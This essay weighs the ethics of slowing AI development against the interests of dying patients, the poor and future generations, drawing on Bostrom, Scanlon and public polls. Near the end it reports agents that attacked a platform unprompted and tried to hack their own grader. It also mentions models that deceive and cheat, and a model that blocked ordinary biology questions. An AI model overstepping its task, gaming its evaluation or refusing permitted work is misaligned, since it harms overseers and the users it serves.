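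Bostrom finds it more plausible to count total lifespan, which treats the two patients equally. On the table's figures, however, the grandson is worse off, because he can expect to live to 80 and his grandmother is already 85. Bostrom expects the opposite in rich countries. If life expectancy keeps rising as it has recently, today's children will benefit from decades of medical progress, and people now around 80 will have the shortest total lives. That progress would have to give the grandson more than ten years beyond the 60 more years he now expects for him to live longer than his grandmother. In poor countries, where many children die in infancy, Bostrom says it isn't obvious who is worse off.

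This disagreement about medical progress has a limited effect on the weights, because the grandmother's total of 90 years is close to the grandson's 80. A square-root g gives him only 6% more weight than her, and Adler's steeper g gives him 27% more. If progress reversed their positions, she would get the extra weight, and it would be about as small.

There is an exception if a way to live for 200 years is coming in three decades even without superintelligence. Anyone who would die before then would be far worse off than anyone who would live to see it, and Bostrom thinks this strengthens the case for speed. But the young would also lose much less by waiting, since they could expect long lives without taking the gamble.

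The "full cup" is Bostrom's name for the idea that it is bad to die before about 70 but not much better to live beyond it. Anyone who believes this should want a significantly longer delay, because centuries of extra life would be worth little, although a better life would still be worth having. A failed launch would do most of its harm to the young, who would lose years before 70. The young would also have the claim to priority, since they might never reach that age.

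### What a fair innings would require

The "full cup" view is easy to dismiss because many people over 70 enjoy being alive, but a related view in medical ethics is much harder to answer. John Harris argued in *The Value of Life* (1985) that everyone should have an equal chance of reaching a normal lifespan, which he called a fair innings. Any years beyond that are "the sort of bonus which may be canceled" when others need help to reach it (quoted in Adler, Ferranna and colleagues, *Fair innings?*, 2021). Alan Williams (1997) proposed building this idea into health policy by giving more weight to people who can expect fewer years of healthy life overall.

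In a test case from the philosopher Greg Bognar, a doctor has one dose of a drug and two patients, aged 20 and 70, each of whom would live another ten healthy years with it and die without it. The gains are equal, but many people would give the drug to the younger patient, and Adler and colleagues cite surveys in which the public also favors the young. Bostrom's two patients with the genetic condition are no objection to this preference, because they would die at the same age without the therapy, whereas Bognar's would die at 20 and 70.

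Adler and colleagues go further and prove that prioritarians who measure well-being over whole lives must accept a version of the fair innings view. Suppose a life has at most three stages, each worth one unit. Without help, a younger patient will die after one stage and an older patient after two, and a drug would give either of them one more. With a square-root g, moving the younger patient from one unit to two adds 0.41, and moving the older patient from two to three adds 0.32. The general result holds whether one applies g to people's chances or to how their lives turn out, a choice that divides prioritarians on other questions. It assumes that young and old face the same risks and earn the same incomes at each age, so it leaves out the future medical progress that leads Bostrom to think the young are better off.

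Applied to superintelligence, the fair innings view gives the grandson a strong case for delay. If a launch fails next week, he will have had 20 years and his grandmother 85. If the launch is delayed and she dies in the meantime, she will still have had a long life, and he can say that he is only asking for a good chance at the same.

Bostrom replies mainly to the "full cup". He suspects that people who find it appealing are confusing age with what usually accompanies old age, such as illness, pain, loneliness and the prospect of more of the same. Superintelligence might restore an old woman to full health, with her friends and family beside her and centuries of life ahead. It is hard to see why her life should then be worth less to her because she was born 70 years ago.

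He adds that even now, old people in poor health value their time highly. Joel Tsevat and colleagues (1998) studied hospital patients aged 80 and over and found that more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The people who would make decisions on the patients' behalf underestimated how reluctant the patients were to give up time. A year later, the surviving patients were willing to give up even less.

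The study is good evidence against the "full cup", but it doesn't quite support a risky launch. A 20% chance of immediate death takes an average of 2.4 months from someone with a year left. That is more than most of these patients would give up for excellent health alone, so they would need the promise of extra years as well. The study also doesn't undermine the fair innings view, because Harris can agree that the grandmother loves her life and still think that her grandson should have his turn.

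One of Bostrom's footnotes contains a better reply. A fair innings depends on what is normal, so if people normally lived to 500, it would presumably be much longer than 70 or 80 years. The grandmother has had hardly more of her share than her grandson has of his, if a share is measured against the centuries a successful launch might bring. But this helps her only if the launch succeeds. If it fails, nobody will live to 500, and the grandson will have missed most of an ordinary life.

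Priority for the young does not settle the matter against her either, since she has so much more to lose from delay. Adler and colleagues allow that an older person can come first if her gain is large enough. Apart from the "full cup", the measure in the table that counts her long life most heavily against her is years already had. Even on that measure, it takes three grandsons to outweigh her.

The case is much simpler for a ten-year-old with a year to live. She has few years left and has had few so far, her whole life will be short, and she is far from having had a full one. She is among the worst off by every measure, and she has as little time to wait as the oldest people alive. Most of the 62 million people who die in a given year are much older than she is, but about five million are children under five. A prioritarian can argue for speed on behalf of dying children without first showing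 that a woman who has reached 85 is unlucky.

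## The contractualist case: what could be said to someone who dies waiting

Prioritarians could still decide against the dying ten-year-old. They would give her interests extra weight, but they also add up everyone's gains, so a slight increase in safety for billions of healthy people could outweigh her life. Scanlon's contractualism, at least as he first presented it, rules out adding up different people's gains in this way. Under it, anyone who wants to slow AI would have to compare her loss with what some other single person stands to lose.

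### How the test works

To find out whether an act is wrong, a contractualist starts with a principle that would permit it and asks whom the principle would burden. Each of those people can object to what would happen to them or to how the principle treats them, but they can't object on behalf of a group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, these personal complaints needn't be about well-being. If a hospital gave out medicine by race, a patient who was denied it could object to being treated that way, even if a lottery would have left someone else just as ill.

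The contractualist then looks at the alternatives to the principle, which will usually burden somebody too. If every alternative would burden someone else more, the person objecting to the principle can't reasonably insist on her objection. If there is an alternative that nobody objects to as strongly as she objects to the principle, she can reasonably reject the principle. The act is wrong if every other principle permitting it can be reasonably rejected in the same way. An objection counts even if nobody voices it, which matters here because the people who would die waiting include small children.

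### Jones and the World Cup

In Scanlon's best-known example, which Bertram (2006) quotes in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, electrical equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station. It has mashed his hand and is giving him extremely painful shocks. Nobody can free him without turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, and the station is broadcasting a World Cup match that won't finish for an hour. His injury won't get any worse if he waits.

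Suppose a billion people are watching. Each would lose fifteen minutes of football. That adds up to about 28,500 years, but no single viewer would bear the total loss. None could reasonably tell Jones that missing fifteen minutes is worse than an hour of electric shocks. Jones can therefore reject any principle that permits leaving him there, however many people are watching.

Bertram, who may have been joking, doubted that most people would agree. A commenter beneath the post raised the more serious problem that Jones is suffering a harm while the viewers are only missing a benefit. That could explain why he comes first without any ban on adding up the viewers' claims. But most people would surely still turn off the transmitter even if the interruption gave every viewer a mild headache.

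### The patient's complaint

Suppose a woman has an illness that will kill her in two years unless it is cured, and her government wants to slow AI. The principle behind its policy is roughly "slow AI whenever this makes a catastrophe less likely, even if some patients die who would otherwise have been cured". She could lose all the years a cure might have given her. A healthy young man who favors the slowdown would be somewhat less likely to die in a catastrophe.

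Supporters of the slowdown will point out that billions of people would benefit. If it lowered everyone's risk of death by only one in ten thousand, it would save 820,000 of the world's 8.2 billion people on average. But they can't justify the slowdown to the patient with this total, for the same reason that nobody could cite the 28,500 years of football to Jones. Each person gains only a one in ten thousand better chance of staying alive, which is very little next to what the patient might lose.

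The important difference between her case and Jones's is that he is certain to go free if somebody turns off the transmitter, whereas she might die even if nobody slows AI. A contractualist has to decide how much this weakens her complaint.

### Bednets or asteroids

Rethink Priorities, a research group that studies how to do the most good, addressed the same problem in *If Contractualism, Then AMF* (2023), by Bob Fischer and an anonymous collaborator. The paper examines whether a donor could justify moving money from the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which supplies bednets, to work on preventing human extinction. In its hypothetical case, the donor has to explain the decision to a desperately poor person whose child may die because of it.

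To bring in uncertainty, Fischer and a collaborator describe Amy, who has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, and 200 other people who each have a 1% chance. You can remove Amy's risk or all of theirs, but not both. On average, helping the 200 would save two lives and helping Amy would save half a life. But Amy stands to gain 50 times as much as any of the others, so Fischer and the collaborator think a contractualist should probably help her. They measure each person's claim ex ante, by how much help would improve that person's prospects, a choice contractualists dispute.

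A bednet slightly lowers the chance that a child in a malarial region will die, while a donation toward stopping asteroids lowers each living person's chance of dying by far less. On this view, people who don't exist yet have even weaker claims, because any particular one of them is very unlikely to be born. The donor should therefore buy bednets.

Fischer and his collaborator assume that work against extinction might lower the risk by one basis point, or one in ten thousand. They concede that work on AI would be the better choice if the danger to people now alive were high enough and the donor could reduce it by enough, but they doubt that most people should believe both conditions hold.

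Their argument may prove too much. In the Rethink Priorities discussion of the paper, a commenter imagined Mary, who will almost certainly die of a rare disease unless someone spends a billion dollars on curing her. That money could instead buy bednets for some 330 million people, at about $3 each. No net would benefit anyone nearly as much as the cure would benefit Mary, so a donor who reasons this way should apparently save her and leave the others without nets. Fischer thought this preference for identifiable people was "bad but not a dealbreaker", since every moral theory has some terrible implication. The preference is also a problem for the patient, because most people who hope that AI will save them are more like the bednet recipients than like Mary.

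Supporters of a slowdown owe the patient the same kind of explanation that the donor owes the poor parent, and that explanation must include what some individual stands to gain. But an international slowdown might change the risk of extinction a lot, whereas one donation can hardly change it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) includes a scenario in which a year's pause lowers the risk of catastrophe by tens of percentage points, thousands of times as much as one basis point. The cases also differ because bednets already exist and work, whereas the patient is hoping for a cure that AI may not find in time. And a donor who doesn't give to AMF leaves others free to do so, but a legal ban would stop everyone from building the AI that might save the patient.

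### Two years left, or sixty

The young man may have the stronger complaint if the slowdown reduces risk by more and the cure is less certain. Suppose unslowed AI has a 5% chance of curing the patient and giving her 30 more years, and a slowdown would remove that chance. Her expected loss is 1.5 years. Suppose also that the young man has 60 years left and the slowdown lowers his risk of dying in a catastrophe by five percentage points. That is worth three years to him, twice her expected loss. But if her chance of a cure were 20%, her expected loss would be six years, twice his expected gain.

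| Patient's chance of a cure if AI isn't slowed | Her expected loss from a slowdown | His expected gain from a slowdown | Who has the stronger complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 years | 3 years | The young man |
| 10% | 3 years | 3 years | Neither |
| 20% | 6 years | 3 years | The patient |

On these figures, her complaint is stronger whenever her chance of a cure is more than twice the cut in risk. If the slowdown lowered the risk by one percentage point, a 5% chance would be enough. If it lowered the risk by one basis point, the young man would gain about two days. She would also gain from the lower risk, since a catastrophe would kill her too, but with two years left she would gain only about five weeks from a five-point cut.

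In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) is inclined to agree with Derek Parfit that a person's reason to want more years can be stronger if she would be badly off without them. If each of the patient's years counted double for this reason, her claim would be as strong as the young man's even at a 5% chance.

The comparison also changes if AI does more than cure diseases. Suppose a successful launch gave everyone the 1,400 years that Bostrom assumes, and the young man could expect to live to see it even after a delay. A 5% chance of a cure and a five-point cut in risk would then each be worth 70 years. The 60 years he has left without AI would hardly matter, and whoever had more percentage points at stake would have the stronger complaint.

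A short wait harms her much less than a long one. Suppose her 20% chance of a cure is spread evenly over the next two years. A 60-day wait would deprive her of the cure only if the cure would otherwise have arrived in her last 60 days, which has about a 1.6% chance. Her expected loss falls from six years to six months, and the wait would need to lower the risk by only 0.8 percentage points for the young man's complaint to match hers.

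But a contractualist can't compare only a typical patient with a typical young man, because the test depends on the strongest complaint on each side. There may be a patient whose disease AI is about to cure, and whose chance is far above 20%. No one on the other side has a comparable complaint, since even a newborn with 80 years ahead would gain only four expected years from a five-point cut in risk.

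### When the numbers count

It is hard to accept that one such patient could veto a slowdown that would make eight billion people safer. Parfit raised a similar difficulty with a case described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Blue and perhaps a million other people will die at 30 if nobody helps them. We can let Blue live to 70, or we can let everyone, including Blue, live to 35. Blue has by far the strongest individual claim, because she would lose 35 years under the second option, while each of the others would lose only five under the first. Parfit thought it clearly false that we should choose the first.

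Scanlon now thinks it was a mistake to compare only the strongest complaint on each side, since a principle has to take account of everyone's reasons. Suppose a rescuer can reach either one swimmer on one rock or five on another before the tide rises. The lone swimmer's reason to want to live is as strong as any of theirs, so it balances one of them. But nothing balances the other four people's reasons, and she would have to ignore those reasons to insist that the rescuer come to her. When she decides whether her own reason is good enough, she has to consider each of theirs, without combining them into one larger complaint.

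The football fans' combined enjoyment still can't outweigh Jones's agony, because Scanlon now says that their enjoyment isn't relevant to whether we should relieve it. Relevance depends on the decision, not just on how much each person stands to lose. If the station were deciding whether to switch off the transmitter for routine maintenance, the fans' enjoyment would matter, and so would the number watching.

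A healthy person's risk of dying in a catastrophe is surely relevant to the patient's chance of a cure, since both are trying to stay alive. The number of people on each side then matters a great deal. Suppose a year's delay takes a 20% chance of rescue from each of the 62 million people who will die that year. On average, 12.4 million more people would die. Cutting the risk of catastrophe by 0.15 percentage points would be enough to offset those deaths. A cut of five points would save 410 million people, while a cut of 0.01 points would save only 820,000.

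Scanlon hasn't shown that a contractualist can do this calculation. His argument about the rocks applies only when everyone has the same thing at stake, and he knows of no satisfactory general account of when many smaller burdens outweigh a few larger ones. A very small reduction in risk might not be relevant when someone else could lose 30 years of life. Still, under his revision, the patient can't veto a slowdown that would make people substantially safer.

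### Letting her die or stopping the rescue

Supporters of a slowdown could also say that they wouldn't be killing the patient, because her illness would. Contractualists have a reason to care about this, since they think torture is morally much worse than the same injuries from a lightning strike because a person inflicts it. Rethink Priorities similarly assumes that causing a harm is harder to justify than failing to prevent one.

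But people who only fail to help can still do wrong. Under Scanlon's Rescue Principle, we must prevent something very bad from happening to someone if we can do so at a slight or even moderate sacrifice. Here the sacrifice would be accepting the extra risk that comes with faster AI. If that risk were one in ten thousand, it would be about the risk of death a healthy young adult in a rich country faces in seven weeks, and refusing to accept it to save the patient would be hard to defend. An extra risk of five percentage points would equal about 70 years at that rate, which is more than a moderate sacrifice.

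Some people who slow AI are also probably doing more than failing to help. When Anthropic waits 14 days before using its own model to build the next one, it resembles a lifeguard who checks the current before diving in. A legislator who makes everyone stop by law is more like someone who holds the lifeguard back, and who shares the blame if the swimmer drowns. The distinction therefore protects a company that pauses voluntarily much better than it protects the legislator.

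The legislator could answer that this lifeguard has a speedboat and is about to drive it through a crowd of swimmers. Stopping a dangerous rescue is very different from stopping a safe one, and the people in the boat's path also have complaints. But most of us accept some danger to bystanders for the sake of a rescue. In an example from the philosopher Frances Kamm, letting a city's ambulances speed would save five patients for every pedestrian killed, and many people think the city may allow it. So we can't tell whether the legislator wrongs the patient without knowing how dangerous the AI is and how many people it would save.

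### A cure that nobody has found

It may seem odd that someone who dies waiting could have a claim to a medicine that no one has invented, since no one is keeping it from her.

But the patient doesn't need to own the cure, or have a right to it, to complain. Scanlon argues that telling someone "he has a right to do that" doesn't settle anything until we explain what rights are and why they matter. The same goes for telling the patient she has no right to a future medicine. Her complaint is that the policy lowers her chance of living. If a government banned cancer research for ten years, the people whom that research would have saved could object, even though their drugs didn't exist when the ban began. We should discount her complaint because AI might never find the cure, but the 5% or 20% chance she has in the illustration already reflects that. The AI that might kill the young man doesn't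 exist yet either, so we can't dismiss her complaint because the cure doesn't exist without dismissing his as well.

The worry has some merit, though. In the same online discussion, Fischer said that people have weaker claims to large amounts of our resources than to small ones, so the patient can't demand that society spend whatever it takes to invent her cure. She can still object when a government stops companies from trying to invent it at their own expense.

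Another commenter found a stranger problem with claims to the results of research. Suppose a doctor is certain to save Ann but is considering whether to investigate ways of saving Ben or Cara instead. If the doctor investigates, each of the three will have a one-in-three chance of being saved. Ann would lose 67 percentage points, while Ben and Cara would gain only 33 each, so Ann has the strongest complaint and the doctor shouldn't investigate. Yet the doctor could reach the same result in two steps that the test permits. If the doctor considered Ben first, Ann would lose 50 points and Ben would gain 50. If the doctor then added Cara, Ann and Ben would lose 17 points each and Cara would gain 33.

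AI research is extremely exploratory. Nobody knows whose diseases it will cure, so most patients have a much weaker claim to it than a child with malaria has to a drug that is already available. But a test that weighs claims this way also discourages doctors from looking for new treatments. It probably gets something wrong about claims, so it would be unwise to dismiss the patient because of it.

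### Living under a principle

The patient has compared what she and the young man would lose from one decision. Scanlon thinks we should also ask what it would be like to live under the principle behind that decision. One of Parfit's cases shows the difference. Grey could give White an organ, which would shorten Grey's life by a few years and give White many more. Parfit thought contractualism, as Scanlon had stated it, would require the gift. Scanlon replies that everyone has reason to want secure possession of their own organs. White's gain would be insecure anyway, because he would have to give up the organ as soon as someone else could get more years out of it.

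Supporters of a slowdown can argue in a similar way. Suppose a principle forbade delaying any technology if some patient would lose more from the delay than any other person would gain. That principle would rule out much safety testing. The sick would get new treatments sooner, but some of those treatments, and the machines that invented them, would be deadly. The patient would gain her 30 extra years only if the AI that found her cure did not kill her. Over her whole life, she would probably do better under a principle that allowed some delay.

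But she doesn't have a whole life left. Scanlon's answer to Parfit works because each of us might be Grey or White, so each of us has reasons on both sides. People also benefit from a speed limit for years before the day it makes them late to a hospital. Superintelligence may arrive only once, and she loses from the delay. A ten-year-old with a year to live has hardly had time to benefit from anyone's caution. Neither would take much comfort in knowing that the principle is good for most people over 80 years.

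The effects of living under a principle can also count against a slowdown. Almost everyone will be seriously ill one day, and has reason to want assurance that others won't let them die for a trivial gain in safety. Scanlon makes a similar point about promises. Promises would be worthless if people could break them whenever someone else would benefit more, but they can keep their value if there is an exception for someone in serious need. The patient could reasonably reject a principle that let governments slow AI for any reduction in risk, however small. It would be much harder for her to reasonably reject one that allowed a slowdown only when it made each person a good deal safer and lasted no longer than necessary, even though she might die because of the slowdown.

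## The case for slowing made to people alive today

An AI catastrophe would kill the unlucky as well as the lucky, and most of the unlucky are not about to die of anything else. People in extreme poverty, many of them children, are among the worst off over a whole life, and most would lose decades. Comparing a dying patient with a healthy young man leaves these people out, which makes a slowdown look like something the lucky want at the expense of the unlucky.

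A woman in Niger might have 45 years ahead of her, roughly the country's average. A slowdown that cut the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points would gain her 2.25 years in expectation, more than the 1.5 years that a patient with a 5% chance of a cure would lose from the delay. A prioritarian would also give the woman's years extra weight if her life has been worse than the patient's.

She would lose something by waiting, because AI might make her far richer. Suppose a successful launch would make the rest of her life twice as good without lengthening it, and a launch today would carry a 10% risk of killing everyone. A year's delay would be worth it to her if it lowered that risk by about one percentage point. Bostrom is right that poor people have less to lose in their present lives, but a failed launch would also take away the better life she was hoping for.

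The case for slowing AI does not depend on future generations. The essay *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* supports accelerating AI, yet it describes the replacement of humanity by AI as "an absolute disaster for the eight billion human beings currently alive".

### Harm that stops short of catastrophe

AI could also do great damage without killing most people, and those with the fewest defenses may suffer first. In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) use a formula from hazard analysis in which risk equals hazard times exposure times vulnerability. An engineered virus might reach both a banker in Zurich and a farmer in Malawi, but the farmer is much less likely to have a well-equipped hospital nearby or an early vaccine. A cyberattack that shuts down a hospital's computers does the most harm to patients in intensive care. Amodei wrote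 in June 2026 that the strongest models already posed cyber risks and that biological risks might soon follow.

It is less clear who would lose work first. *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports on a 37-country Pew survey in which people in high-income countries were more likely than those in middle-income countries to expect AI to cut jobs. They may be right, since AI is good at office work. But a laid-off accountant in Toronto probably has savings or unemployment benefits, while a laid-off clerk in Kampala may have neither.

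Jecker and colleagues, who include the Ghanaian philosopher Caesar Atuire, think instead that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does to disadvantaged people now and from the good it could do them. This is a fair criticism of anyone who would slow AI only to prevent extinction and ignore everything else that happens to the poor, but it is a weaker reason to set extinction aside. Jecker and colleagues cited an older judgment that the danger was not imminent, but by 2026 some of the people building AI thought it was.

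### A risk nobody agreed to

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) quotes him and Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

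Hubinger's estimate of a 10% risk from AI, spread evenly over a decade, comes to about 1.05% a year, and hardly any of the people exposed to this risk have agreed to it. It would more than double the average person's chance of dying in a year, which is now 0.76%. For a healthy young adult in a rich country, the chance would rise sixteenfold from 0.07%.

A contractualist can treat that as a complaint in its own right, because people may object to how a principle treats them as well as to what they lose under it. Someone who fires a gun into a crowd and misses has still wronged the people in it. The principle here would be something like "a company may expose everyone to a risk of death, without asking them, if it expects its product to do enough good". Even someone who survives the arrival of superintelligence and benefits from it could object to having had no say.

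But we can't reject every principle that lets some people endanger others. Drivers endanger pedestrians who never agreed to it, and most of us accept this because the risk is small, nearly everyone benefits from roads, and drivers have to pass a test and obey speed limits. If Hubinger is anywhere near right, AI development poses a larger risk than driving, and if Coxon is right that neither company "is acting responsibly", it also has weaker precautions. But it may bring greater benefits than roads do, such as a cure for cancer.

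AI companies usually excuse racing by saying that a rival would go ahead anyway. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called racing forward at all costs absurd given the stakes, and that many AI executives believe they can't safely slow down alone. This may excuse a single company, but it doesn't excuse the race as a whole, and it is a reason for a law that binds all the companies at once.

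The lack of consent probably makes a serious risk weigh more, rather than adding a fixed amount to the complaint, since few people would mind not being asked about a one-in-a-billion risk. Suppose a risk that other people impose counts 1.5 times as much as one that nobody imposes. A five-point cut in risk, worth three years to the young man with 60 left, would then count as 4.5 years. The patient's complaint would match his if her chance of a cure were 15%, rather than 10%. That is a real difference, but a patient with a good chance of a cure would still have the stronger complaint.

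### Two people with reason to hurry

Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, learned at 20 that she carried a mutation that gave her a very high risk of breast, ovarian and other cancers. Her mother, who also carries it, developed breast cancer at 45. Pierson is now 35, and for carriers of her mutation the risk of breast cancer rises to one in four by age 40. In *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (The Atlantic, June 2026), she describes having surgeons remove her ovaries a few weeks earlier, which ended her ability to bear children naturally. She would benefit enormously from an AI that cured cancer, but she still hopes for delays in AI development.

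One reason is that Pierson doesn't expect such a cure soon. AI learns fastest where it can experiment freely and generate unlimited data, as in chess, but cancer research depends on biological experiments and patient trials, which take time. Scientists also haven't made full use of the powerful AI tools they already have. Her other reason is that society isn't ready for the other effects of more powerful AI. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it blocked most basic biology questions for fear of bioweapons, which made the model less useful for cancer research than weaker ones. After a government order restricted who could use the model, Anthropic shut it down entirely. According to a summary in Goargula AI News (2026), Pierson would wait longer for medical gains if society used the time to deal with problems such as inequality, surveillance and warfare.

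Pierson answers the suggestion that only people with nothing at stake want AI to slow down. But she thinks she would lose little from a delay, so she isn't giving up a cure she expects to get. Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, whose mother died of cancer in 2018, raises a similar doubt in *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*. He says that if AI really could cure cancer, anyone who slowed it would be "essentially letting people die", but he questions whether it could.

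Dario Amodei, who mentored Pierson when she was a student, doesn't share that doubt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he predicts that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived an early-stage cancer that doctors couldn't have treated fifty years ago. He still concluded in September 2026 that companies must improve their models more slowly.

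Amodei gives two pieces of evidence for changing his mind. The first, he writes, is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. The second is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face. Nobody had asked them to attack it, and it had nothing to do with their task. Individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack the system that was grading it. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Less severe incidents had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

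Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because studying the alignment of that year's models would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack, so researchers can learn from them. He believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong".

This is a strong argument even if only people now alive count. If each year of delay must remove about three quarters of a percentage point of risk, two years would have to bring a 10% risk below about 8.5%. Anyone who expects delay to reduce the risk greatly expects a larger drop than that. The patient could reply that Amodei offers no measurement of how quickly alignment research lowers the risk. Amodei has seen the dangerous behavior firsthand, but his forecast of what a swarm could do within a year is an informed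 guess. He also runs a company that would keep selling AI under his plan, which paces development rather than halting it.

### What people say they want

Neither Pierson nor Amodei can speak for other patients, let alone for the poor, but most Americans seem to agree with them about the pace of AI. Labow (2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, a quarter thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow.

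People in poorer countries are more hopeful about AI. When Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries whether AI would make society better or worse, the answers were most negative in the United States and Canada and most positive in Nigeria, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil (GZERO Media, 2026). *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feeling about AI in 34 of 37 countries. These feelings can change quickly, though. Stanford HAI's *Public opinion* records a 14-point rise in nervousness about AI in India between 2024 and 2025, the largest in any country surveyed, while excitement rose by only two points.

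Comparing people by their own circumstances, rather than by country, gives less reason to conclude that the worst off want AI to go faster. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), a 25-country survey, found that older people, women, people with less education and people who use the internet less were particularly likely to be more concerned than excited. Ipsos (2026) found that people with higher incomes were the least nervous about AI and the most positive. Nigerians may on average be more hopeful than Canadians even if the poorest Nigerians are not.

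The finding about age is awkward for Bostrom's model, in which the old have the most to gain from speed. Older people may not expect that gain. Fewer than half of the Ipsos survey respondents were optimistic that AI would improve their health, and questions about AI in daily life are more likely to make people think of chatbots than of a cure for ageing. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that worry is also growing among the young in the United States. None of these results separate sick people from healthy ones, so they don't show what patients want.

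A survey of 1,864 people aged 18 to 35, in ten African and South Asian countries and the UK, gives some idea of why people are hopeful about AI. Its organizers describe it in *What Will AI Do for Us?* (allAfrica, 2026). More than 70% of respondents in the lower-income countries expected AI to give them better education. A self-employed man in Nepal thought it could give young people there knowledge, digital skills and economic opportunities. But a student in rural Uganda said, "Slowly by slowly, AI is making us dumb," and a student in Zimbabwe complained that companies train their systems on major world languages rather than Shona. In each country, between 32% and 50% of respondents worried about their future income.

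Two-thirds of the respondents used AI every day, so the sample probably leaves out the very poorest people. The answers are good evidence that many young people in poor countries want AI for schooling and work. But today's models can already help with those, so someone could want a better tutor in Shona, for example, without wanting superintelligence sooner.

### What a poll can show about consent

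To consent to something, people need some idea of what they are agreeing to. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that only 14% of adults in India and 12% in Kenya had heard a lot about AI. The rest can hardly have accepted a particular chance of dying from AI in return for a particular chance of a cure, as a patient does before an operation, and they haven't accepted a delay either.

A poll can refute a claim of consent more easily than it can establish one. An AI company can't say that Americans have agreed to its pace when 64% of them think it is too fast. But if a government slows AI, it can't use that majority to show that a dying woman has agreed to wait. About 20 million American adults, or 8%, want AI to go faster, and some of them may have very good reasons. For a contractualist, a majority can't waive the complaint of someone who disagrees with it. Polls of adults also leave out children,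 including a ten-year-old with a year to live.

Häggström suggests that a solid majority of the world should back any decision to build superintelligence. That would still be better than leaving the decision to a few executives. A vote wouldn't remove anyone's complaint about what they stand to lose, but it would partly answer the complaint that nobody asked them.

### Illness is not chosen either

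The patient can reply that she didn't consent to her illness either, and that a child born into extreme poverty didn't consent to poverty. If it is wrong to impose a risk of death on people without their consent, it seems just as wrong to pass a law that keeps people ill or poor for longer.

One person's refusal to consent can't be a veto over how fast AI develops, because AI has to develop at some pace and everyone has not agreed to any single one. If companies needed everyone's permission to build superintelligence, and governments needed everyone's permission to slow them down, neither could act without wronging somebody.

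The two impositions may still differ. But the distinction between doing harm and failing to prevent it doesn't distinguish them, because a legal ban also stops a rescue, and other people's decisions are responsible for some of the world's poverty.

A patient who takes an experimental drug usually risks only her own life. A patient who wants AI to go faster can take her gamble only if eight billion other people take it too, and if it fails they lose lives that weren't otherwise in danger. Those who want to wait also ask something of her, but they leave her with the illness she already had. She can object that she would have had a better chance if they hadn't slowed the research, and this objection is strong when the danger to everyone else is slight. It weakens as the danger grows, because she is asking everyone else to take a larger risk for her sake.

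The owners of an AI company choose how much risk to take, and they could become immensely rich if superintelligence goes well. Supporters of a slowdown mostly gain safety, which the patient shares for as long as she lives, although a badly designed slowdown might also protect the leading companies from competitors.

If the patient says she would accept a 10% chance of dying now for a good chance of a cure, we should believe her. She can accept that risk for herself, but not for the woman in Niger, who has 45 years to lose and may never have heard that anyone is taking it.

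## The longtermist case for caution

If AI kills everyone, the people who would have lived over the next million years or more will never exist, and nobody can consult them beforehand. Longtermists think this loss matters far more than anything that could happen to the eight billion people alive now. Their case for slowing AI is therefore very strong, but it gives very little weight to the patient who might die during the delay.

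### A delay of ten million years

The best-known version of the argument, Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003), begins as a case for hurrying. Stars are already giving off energy that a civilization settled around them could use. Bostrom supposes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10 trillion stars and that each could support 10 billion people. If people live for a century, every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than 10 trillion potential lives. A total utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible no matter whose it is, seems to have every reason to rush.

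But a delay loses only a small part of that future, whereas extinction loses all of it. If civilization could last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1% of that time. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would gain 1% on average, so the two roughly balance. Galaxies last for several billion years, which is why Bostrom says that reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years. The number of people each star could support doesn't affect the comparison, because it multiplies the loss and the gain equally.

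On the same assumptions, delaying superintelligence by a year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about one in a billion. If only people now alive count, the reduction must be more than seven million times as large. In the earlier example, where a 20% risk falls by a tenth each year, the best wait for people now alive was eight months, or about eleven years with the real death rate. A total utilitarian considering a billion years should wait about 160 years, by which time everyone alive today would have died unless someone had found another way to stop ageing.

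The best wait is 160 years if nothing else threatens humanity in the meantime. If there were also a 0.1% chance each year that a war or an engineered plague would end humanity, and superintelligence would remove this danger, the best wait would fall to 29 years. So longtermists can have reasons to hurry, but saving the patient adds very little to them, because her life is a tiny part of the total value at stake.

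### Two questions, 23 years apart

Bostrom conceded in 2003 that this reasoning doesn't work for someone with a person-affecting view. If nobody then alive would live to see space settled, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of some six billion people. Bostrom called that a large disaster, but one on broadly the same scale as poverty, hunger and disease, so a person-affecting utilitarian would find it hard to decide which to work on.

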